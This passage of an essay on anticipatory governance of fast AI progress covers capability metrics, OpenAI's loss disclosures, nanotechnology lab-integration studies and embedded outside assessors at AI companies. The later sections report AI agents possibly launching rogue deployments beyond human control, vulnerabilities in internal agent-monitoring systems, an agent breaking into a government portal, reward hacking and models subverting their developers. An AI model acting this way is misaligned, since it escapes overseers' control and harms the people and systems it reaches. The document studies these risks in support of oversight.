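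Lazar thinks that even AI able to transform every part of society is probably within the horizon, because today's frontier companies would most likely build it and it would resemble their current systems. But the horizon depends on what people know, so a member of the public who has used last year's model can't see as far ahead as an engineer who has used next year's.

### What outsiders can measure

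Anyone with access to a released model can test it. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with a rate of 6 points a year for other models. A forecaster who projected the slower rate from September 2024 would have expected a gain of 12 points in two years, while the faster rate gives 28.

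So a trend can be a good guide until developers change their methods, and developers are the first to know when they do. Outsiders also disagree about when progress sped up. Epoch AI finds that progress accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024 on its own index, but by 40 percent in October 2024 on METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete. Whether an acceleration appears at all also depends on the test. Epoch AI compared four measures and found no acceleration in one, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

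According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's estimate of the doubling time for task length has halved, to about three and a half months for recent models. At that rate, task length would more than triple over a six-month delay before release, instead of growing by a factor of 1.8 as it would at the earlier rate.

Even when outsiders agree on the scores, they can disagree about what caused them. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist split the Epoch index by company and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Some observers attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic benefited from large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did. The difference matters because a new training method may give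 a single boost, whereas AI that helps build better AI could keep speeding up progress. Public scores are consistent with both explanations, but Anthropic's internal records could help decide between them.

Outsiders can learn something about a developer's computing power from its data centres and chip purchases, but a developer that finds a more efficient training method gets more from the same chips. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in a comment that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Even an exact figure for computing power would not show what a model can do. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that test scores are calculated from a model's raw predictions in several steps, which weaken the relationship between the score and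 the model's scale.

The forecasters who follow AI most closely have had to make large changes to their predictions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast saw only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Nobody yet knows whether the new forecast is more accurate, but the two can't both have been good guides to policy. The main evidence for the change was an estimate that, inside one company, AI was already speeding up research.

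### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures for pretraining loss that no outsider could have obtained by testing its products. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the figures as log-perplexity, an equivalent measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to use this measure to compare their models and agree on common limits.

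OpenAI's figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and the later model's to a choice among 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

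METR calculated the trend two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. The lines met in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, some seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one.

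The public therefore learned of the change about nine months after it began. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the record also shows similar losses for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separated them. Contrary to a common impression, then, most of the improvement in OpenAI's products over that time came from later stages of training. Users had seen the products improve but could not tell why. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining could still produce gains.

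The seven-fold figure may be unreliable. The set of test text is small, and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of measurement. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the jump. People who followed OpenAI knew that it had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and the steep trend may not continue. gw treats this as the default explanation, without claiming to know that it is right. These signs could also have led attentive outsiders to expect some improvement, although they had no way to measure it.

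Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the index's recent rate. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a break that does not appear in the Epoch index. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

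Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to limits based on it. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the gaming problem with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it is.

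The objection applies more to future figures than to past ones. OpenAI had little reason to distort GPT-4's loss when it trained the model, because no rule depended on the number. If a limit depended on such a figure, outsiders would need to check the test text and the training as well as the result. They can't now, because the test text comes from OpenAI's private code.

Pachocki acknowledged that the record gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Economists' models of disclosure predict that firms will stay silent to avoid helping competitors in this way, yet OpenAI published, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. But OpenAI chose when to publish and told everyone, including its rivals, at the same time, so a government that wanted to prepare got no head start.

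### A citizens' panel on frontier AI

*Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative, is the fullest attempt to apply responsible innovation to very fast AI progress. An OpenAI model wrote it, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it. It starts from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves, companies and states guard their breakthroughs, and governments race one another. It concludes that the usual methods of responsible innovation assume time to think and a willingness to share, and were not built for speed, secrecy or geopolitical rivalry.

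The paper synthesizes existing writing and depends on one scenario, so it is weak evidence that the methods have already failed. It calls them insufficient by themselves, not obsolete. Its point about speed does not depend on the scenario. The British nanotechnology inquiry took a year. On METR's faster estimate, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would grow about tenfold during such an inquiry, and the participants would have discussed models that were outdated by the end.

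Secrecy is harder to get around. Suppose a panel on the Danish model had met in August 2026 to discuss frontier AI. The organisers could have described the released models, their test scores and the goals that companies had announced, such as OpenAI's plan for an automated research intern by September. They could not have told the panel that OpenAI's pretraining had been improving seven times faster since February. Nor could they have mentioned the agent that had broken into the Australian Medicare portal in June, because OpenAI had not yet told the Australian government. If the panel had asked how long AI agents run inside the companies without human steering, it would have had to rely on whatever the companies chose to release.

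A regulator can solve part of this problem by receiving information in confidence, but this is harder for a citizens' panel, whose authority comes partly from deliberating in the open. The British academies were able to put their evidence on a website for everyone to check, but if a company briefed a panel in secret, the public would have to take the panel's conclusions on trust. The company would also still have chosen what went into the briefing.

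However, citizens can answer some questions without access to developers' secrets. They can decide which risks they would accept for which benefits, and what they would want done if a developer made a particular finding. They can do this before the finding is made, so the speed of the technology is also less of a problem. For example, a panel in 2025 could have discussed how soon a company must tell a government that one of its agents has entered a public system, and whether twelve weeks would be acceptable.

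## Social scientists inside nanotechnology and synthetic biology laboratories

Unlike a citizens' panel, a social scientist or ethicist placed in a laboratory can watch the work and ask about it. In anticipatory governance, this practice is called integration.

In the 1990s, the Human Genome Project in the United States paid for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. Macnaghten, Kearnes and Wynne, in *Nanotechnology, governance and public deliberation*, object that such programmes took the technology as given and had no means of influencing the research. Congress went further in its 2003 nanotechnology Act. Phelps and Fisher (2011), in *Legislating the Laboratory?*, consider the Act more explicit than any earlier federal programme about feeding societal concerns into research and development. The Act still left open what a social scientist should do in a laboratory.

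### Midstream modulation

*Midstream Modulation of Technology*, by Erik Fisher of Arizona State University and his colleagues Mahajan and Mitcham, divides decisions about a technology into upstream, midstream and downstream. Funders and policymakers decide upstream what research to authorise. Scientists and engineers decide midstream how to carry it out. Users, markets and regulators decide downstream whether to adopt the results.

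The midstream, when research is under way, offers a partial way out of the Collingridge dilemma because results are already coming in while researchers are still adjusting their aims. Fisher and colleagues use "midstream modulation" to mean altering research at this stage in light of wider social concerns, within the limits researchers already face.

Those limits are tight because money, equipment, expertise and the laws of physics constrain what a researcher can do. The method therefore begins by making researchers aware of the social influences that already affect their decisions. They may then start to take these influences into account deliberately. Fisher and colleagues admit that opportunities to change a technology's course may be few, and that greater awareness may not change what anyone does. They expect the method to work best alongside others, such as public engagement.

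### How the laboratory studies worked

Fisher first tried the method himself in a study lasting 33 months. The Socio-Technical Integration Research project (STIR), funded by the National Science Foundation, then tested whether a shorter version would work elsewhere. *STIR*, the project's annual report (Fisher and Guston, 2012), describes how ten doctoral students from nine universities each joined two laboratories, for a total of twenty laboratories in ten countries. Each student's two laboratories did similar research in different places, so the student could compare how local policies and habits affected them. The student questioned researchers in both, so neither was a control.

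Daan Schuurbiers, one of the ten students, did use a rough control group. *What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers 2011) reports on eight doctoral students in molecular biology, four at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and four at Arizona State. He followed two at each university for twelve weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. He only interviewed the other four, one from each of the same research groups, at the beginning and end.

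Schuurbiers attended laboratory meetings and regularly took the four students through a protocol, a set of headings for describing a decision. One of the students at Delft wanted to add a gene to a micro-organism, and his choice fits the headings like this:

- **Opportunity:** he needed a gene with particular properties.
- **Considerations:** he had discussed technical points with his supervisors, such as the gene's availability and scientific novelty. When Schuurbiers asked, he added that he was uneasy about putting "a piece of human" in a micro-organism.
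- **Alternatives:** a human gene and a mouse gene would both work. He said he would mind less if someone synthesised the human sequence from scratch.
- **Outcome:** he used the mouse gene.

An ethical worry had therefore already affected the experiment, although the student had never discussed it with his supervisors. Schuurbiers did not change this decision, but his questions revealed the reason for it. He and the student then discussed whether a gene is only a string of chemicals and how scientists should respond to public concern.

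Schuurbiers also drew a chart of each project, which the student corrected before they met again. One student in Arizona realised from his chart that he had taken on too many lines of research. Another found a calculation error while preparing to explain his work, though he partly credited an upcoming group meeting. This help mattered because the students were more willing to discuss ethics with someone useful to them.

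### What changed in the laboratories

Researchers often began by denying that they made decisions. A laboratory director told Shannon Conley, another STIR student, "We don't really make decisions around here." Researchers often acknowledged their choices only after several weeks of observation and discussion.

Some then changed what they did. At the end of one of his studies, Schuurbiers told the research group that people who wore two layers of gloves to protect their skin from a harmful chemical were opening cupboards without removing the outer layer. This started an argument about safety rules, especially the rule on lab coats, which nobody seemed to wear. Within days, several members of the group were wearing their coats again.

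In another case, a STIR student, Bastien Miorin, asked an environmental engineering group how it disposed of nanomaterials. One researcher called the discussion "a waste of time" and dismissed possible public concerns. Soon afterwards he stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether they counted as hazardous. The group could not settle the question, which pointed to a gap in policy that officials might not have noticed without someone who knew how laboratories worked day to day.

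Other changes affected the research more directly. A researcher in Britain was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates, and had found nothing in the wet cycle. After the idea came up in a session using the protocol, he switched to the dry cycle, where he found a good deal. A genetics laboratory began a newsletter for patients during Conley's study.

These results are modest, and the evidence for them has weaknesses. The students who tried to bring about the changes also recorded them, and Fisher and Guston were reporting on their own project. Fisher and Guston say only that discussion "may be related to" the changes in practice, and that altered research decisions followed occasionally. Without comparable laboratories that had no visitor, nobody can tell how many of these changes would have happened anyway. Schuurbiers's four controls help little, because he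 quotes some of their interviews but does not measure whether the students he followed changed more than the controls did. He also warns against generalising from so few people.

There is also little evidence of lasting effects. A year and a half after Schuurbiers left his second laboratory, its director said some changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought changes lasted only when they related to a student's own research motivations. If so, the method may work least well where safety conflicts with a researcher's interests.

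The studies also do not show that a visitor can change a laboratory's goals. All eight of Schuurbiers's participants believed that research benefits society, but they found it harder to say how their own projects would. They defended unrestricted academic research, although most of the projects depended mainly on private funding and had to deliver practical applications. Schuurbiers got the students he followed to see this tension, but he does not claim that this led any of them to change direction. In another STIR study, Federica Lucivero told an American laboratory that it was justifying its work with two contradictory visions. The director replied that it might be approaching the time to reconsider the research agenda, but did not commit to doing so.

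Laboratory researchers usually learned the most from these studies. This partly avoids the problem of secrecy, because they already have the facts and can act on them at once. But regulators and the public are no better informed unless the social scientists or the researchers pass something on.

### Synthetic biology and the limits of collaboration

In 2006 the anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett made a more ambitious attempt in synthetic biology, the design of new genes, cells and other biological parts. They set up a Human Practices group inside SynBERC, an American research centre funded by the National Science Foundation, and were supposed to address the ethical and security questions that the centre's work raised. They hoped to define problems together with the biologists, in a way that would change both disciplines, rather than act as watchdogs or comment on consequences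 after the biologists had chosen their projects.

Rabinow and Bennett recount in their 2012 book *Designing Human Practices* that the centre ultimately rejected the experiment. They put much of the blame on its internal politics. This is one side's account, and a biologist might reasonably have asked what the anthropologists were contributing to the research. Such doubts could plausibly have caused trouble, since the students in Schuurbiers's study took an interest in wider questions only once the conversations were helping them with their own work.

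Embedded researchers also lacked power in the friendlier STIR studies. Anthony Stavrianakis, who worked in American and Swiss synthetic biology laboratories for the project, observed that an embedded ethicist has no "jurisdiction" when there is serious disagreement. Schuurbiers quotes the remark and adds that a guest can't let criticism disrupt good relations with the hosts. One of Stavrianakis's participants at first expected "ethics" to be intrusive and unproductive, but later said that ethics and science could work well together. Her change of view is encouraging, but one would also expect it if his presence had posed no threat to her work.

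In Britain, Jane Calvert and Paul Martin distinguished two roles for social scientists in this kind of research. In Phelps and Fisher's summary, a contributor studies the social implications and helps others discuss them, sometimes as a stand-in for the public. A collaborator works with the scientists in ways that could alter the research agenda. SynBERC's anthropologists wanted to be collaborators, and so did the STIR students, though on a smaller scale. In a 2016 article, Andrew Balmer, Calvert and colleagues offered rules of thumb for collaboration between natural and social scientists, including openly discussing the goals that the two sides do not share.

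Funders may have had a narrower role in mind for social scientists. Two promoters of the American nanotechnology programme said that societal research would help the country benefit from the technology "sooner, better and with greater confidence". Macnaghten and colleagues, who quote them, warn that this view makes social science a "social lubricant" for commercialisation. They wanted social scientists to be able to ask who needs a technology, who controls it and why researchers are developing it instead of something else. These questions are harder for a guest in a laboratory to raise than lab coats or waste disposal.

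### What a decade of nanotechnology governance left behind

Small changes in many laboratories could still add up to something, particularly if they fed into policy. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream?*, assessed the wider results by reviewing nearly 90 scholarly papers on nanotechnology and governance published from 2003 to 2013. (The "midstream" of his title refers mainly to voluntary measures such as codes of conduct and certification, and not to Fisher's laboratory method.)

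Bosso found that scholars writing the early papers worried about how new and different nanotechnology was. In later papers, they increasingly treated its risks as variations on familiar ones. Regulators already knew about asbestos and silica, so they could suspect that inhaling tiny particles might be dangerous without needing a new science. Scholars were by then more concerned about the regulators' powers and resources.

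Those powers had changed very little. Nanomaterials came to market under American environmental laws that mostly dated from 1969 to 1976. The Environmental Protection Agency had not tried to use the main chemicals law to take a substance off the market since 1991, when a court severely narrowed its options. In 2016 Congress agreed to revise that law, partly because people expected a wave of new nanomaterials. Critics called the improvements modest, and Bosso thought that fundamental reform would probably require a crisis. Federal spending on nanotechnology's environmental, health and safety risks rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, but was still only about 5 percent of federal nanotechnology research spending.

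Bosso credits the decade's public funding with creating a loose network of experts who understood nanotechnology's social consequences and did not depend on industry or government for their positions. Most of the funding specific to nanotechnology had ended by 2016, but these people were still teaching and advising. Bosso calls this "no trivial legacy". He had received some of the same funding, and he does not measure how much the network changed any product or rule. His assessment still suggests that anticipatory governance did more to build expertise than to give anyone leverage.

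### Why the laboratories let them in

Social scientists got into these laboratories more easily because public funders wanted them there, the laboratory researchers expected to publish their results, and the visitors posed little threat.

A public funder can make integration a condition of a grant, and the 2003 Act gave American agencies a reason to do so. But the researchers in Schuurbiers's studies took part voluntarily, and most of their projects ran mainly on private money. Public money mattered most there because it paid for the visiting social scientist. It also helped that he was asking to enter a university, where outsiders are common.

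A company is a harder test. From April to August 2009, a STIR researcher joined a small nanomaterials firm in Colorado, which Phelps and Fisher give the pseudonym Rocky Mountain Nanomaterials. The firm had grown out of university research and used a patented process. It had two founding executives, four scientists with doctorates and an operations manager. The researcher met two of the scientists every week, attended project meetings and obtained company documents with permission.

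Economic concerns far outweighed the others in the firm's decisions. "We can raise money with green," one researcher said of renewable energy. Safety was the only social concern that every participant mentioned. When a new project required hydrazine, a hazardous chemical used in rocket fuel, one participant offered to ask the largest producer how to handle it safely. But the scientists seldom raised questions about power or who would benefit unless the visitor prompted them. These subjects did not occur to the scientists as part of their decisions, and Phelps and Fisher saw no deliberate attempt to avoid them.

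So a firm with trade secrets can admit a social scientist even if it does not intend to publish everything. This firm gave its permission and appeared under a false name. As a result, outsiders learned something about how a nanomaterials company makes decisions, but could not put pressure on this one. The firm is also weak evidence about companies in general, because it was tiny and still worked closely with a university.

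Larger companies were less certain to cooperate. *Nanotechnology, Business, and Anticipatory Governance* (Davies 2011) summarises a workshop that the Arizona nanotechnology centre held in May 2011 for people from business, law, policy and campaigning organisations. A speaker from a semiconductor research body, who had checked with colleagues, said companies already did much of this kind of thinking informally. Other participants were unsure how widely this was true, or whether integration could extend to a whole company. They also doubted that access would be easy, because firms were short of time and put their own business first. Small firms sometimes "go dark" for a while, leaving no patents for outsiders to find.

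None of these cases shows that a company would admit someone able to cause it trouble. The STIR visitors were mostly doctoral students who asked questions, had no authority and sometimes helped with the work. Conley learned a standard technique for copying DNA in her first laboratory and helped a scientist in her second get better results. The visitors' harmlessness therefore seems to matter more for access than public funding or publication.

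A frontier AI company could admit an ethicist on similar terms. The ethicist might well help its engineers make some better decisions, but would have to work quickly, because the company's models could change a good deal in twelve weeks, the time Schuurbiers spent with his students. A government would learn little, though, from an ethicist who could not name the company or report what the company wanted to keep secret. Outside assessors in AI companies need to be able to do both. This would make them more useful to the government, but companies would be less willing to admit them.

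## Assessors placed inside AI companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its non-public systems, records or staff. Like the social scientists in nanotechnology laboratories, embedded assessors need their host's permission. But their job is to judge how safe the company's work is, and they name the company when they publish.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit outside assessors. In an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Dario Amodei asked every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". This means the same access as company staff who do comparable risk work, including internal tools and open conversation with colleagues. The team would check that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both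 the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this unilaterally. He cited the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues for placing evaluators inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have tampered with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its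 monitors cover every use of a model, and evaluators can't learn about these by testing the model. The Medicare breach in Australia supports Apollo's argument because an internal agent carried it out during training and evaluation.

Apollo concludes that assessors need the same access as employees. For the reasons Apollo gives, assessors do need to see models during development, but a company could also arrange that through scheduled tests of unfinished models. The main advantage of employee-level access is that assessors can follow up anything odd without negotiating for each new document.

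### Three arrangements compared

METR, the organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, ran a pilot with four companies in early 2026 and described it in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Some of its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, which led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave.

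| | METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Six weeks from early December for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Subject | Whether AI agents inside the companies could escape human control | How much AI was speeding up AI research | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring during training and internal use |
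| Access | The most capable internal models and a wide range of internal information | Internal figures and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Selected models, training records, tests and staff, varying by assessor |
| What the company can keep out | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information | Confidential information, some interview material, and Transluce's results on internal-only models |
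| What the assessor can reveal about this | METR noted redactions it considered highly relevant | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected the conclusions |
| Main result | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as before | Work was only beginning in early December |

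### Choosing the assessor and the subject

In all three arrangements, an assessor could start work only with the company's agreement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says assessors should understand frontier models and how tests of them can go wrong, own no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with other organisations.

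In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce explains that OpenAI must also approve each staff member who takes part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check people before showing them its most valuable secrets. But it could also use the check to turn away someone whose earlier work embarrassed it, although such a refusal would be hard to explain to the other assessors.

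AI companies often want to hire the people best able to judge them. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The problem can also affect a whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols for the new assessments include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

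The companies and assessors then agree on a subject. METR's pilot covered each company's internal use of AI as a whole, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals whether or not a company was about to release a model. OpenAI has given each assessor a narrower task. Apollo will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not lead models to attempt subversion.
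- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures the company's monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run, so outsiders could infer little about OpenAI's other training runs from a clean result. Transluce will examine how well the company's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted.

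Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count Goodfire as a fourth independent check.

A company can also narrow what assessors examine after work has started. Anthropic and METR had planned a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. It would have given outsiders rare evidence of a company's priorities beyond its own promises. METR was at least free to report that Anthropic had dropped the check.

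### What METR found in the four companies

For the pilot, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which non-public facts the public report could include, and then wrote the public report.

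METR asked whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one that would hold out well against serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

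The public report came out on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. By METR's faster estimate of AI progress, the tasks models could complete would have become about 50% longer in that time. The companies, which could do the most about the problem, learned of the findings sooner through their private reports.

Companies have also let METR staff search for specific weaknesses. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. On 22 October METR published similar findings about OpenAI's system, which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tested for three weeks. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. This work gives a company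 facts it can act on immediately. Outsiders learn that the monitoring had gaps, but have to rely on the company's statement that it closed them.

### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its assessment at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

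The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR could include models that Anthropic had never released, because it knew when each had become available to most employees. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the figure look more certain than it is. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned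 to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR also used evidence that it could not publish. For well-specified tasks, most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have answers that someone can grade. Nobody knows how far the gains extend to open-ended work, such as choosing what to research.

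METR learned more about the causes of the acceleration than anyone could have from public scores. The records ruled out faster growth in computing power. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace had exactly doubled, Anthropic without AI's help would have been working about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders had disagreed about whether Anthropic's progress in late 2025 came from AI agents or from a new style of training. METR's account is consistent with both explanations.

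In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, because a researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

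Including the unreleased models clearly affected the result. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The internal scores make that explanation much harder to defend. They also suggest that the faster pace may last, which a government would most want to know when deciding how quickly to prepare.

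METR still did not have full access. It had more than it expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own test scores for them.

### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models has a public and a private version, and METR read both. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative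 than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but Anthropic left out its doubt. A reader would have concluded that the company was below the threshold, without knowing that Anthropic thought this might be wrong.

The doubt was relevant to Anthropic's safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in her own post. Based on METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, it seemed to her that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

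Only someone who had seen both versions could have made this comparison, but it required no difficult science or access to the models. Anthropic deserves some credit for not using its redaction right to remove the private wording.

### What companies can remove

A redaction right contractually allows a company to remove non-public information from an assessor's published report. Anthropic's right covered any non-public information. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but METR wrote that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

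*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further in the coming year. This may be the most important finding for anyone hoping to act early, but readers cannot examine the analysis behind it. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

Anthropic said that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Helping rivals catch up could intensify a race, which is a real safety concern. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders who cannot see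 the evidence cannot tell how much of it needed protection.

In METR's earlier pilot, the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR said so in the report only if it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. The report therefore left out some interesting supporting details without saying so. A company could also withdraw silently at any time before approving the use of its information. The report names four participants, but readers cannot rule out that another company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

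A company that stays silent can pass for one with nothing to disclose, as in Dye's model of disclosure. OpenAI has made this harder for itself by announcing its assessments in advance, because people will notice if a promised report doesn't appear.

Under its agreements, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is better than Anthropic's unlimited right, but it is hard to enforce because an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will nearly always contain something confidential. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

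Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule has some merit because an employee's casual remark may be wrong, and a company that confirms a statement in writing becomes accountable for it. But a company cannot easily confirm a disagreement among its staff, such as the one METR found at Anthropic over how much AI was helping.

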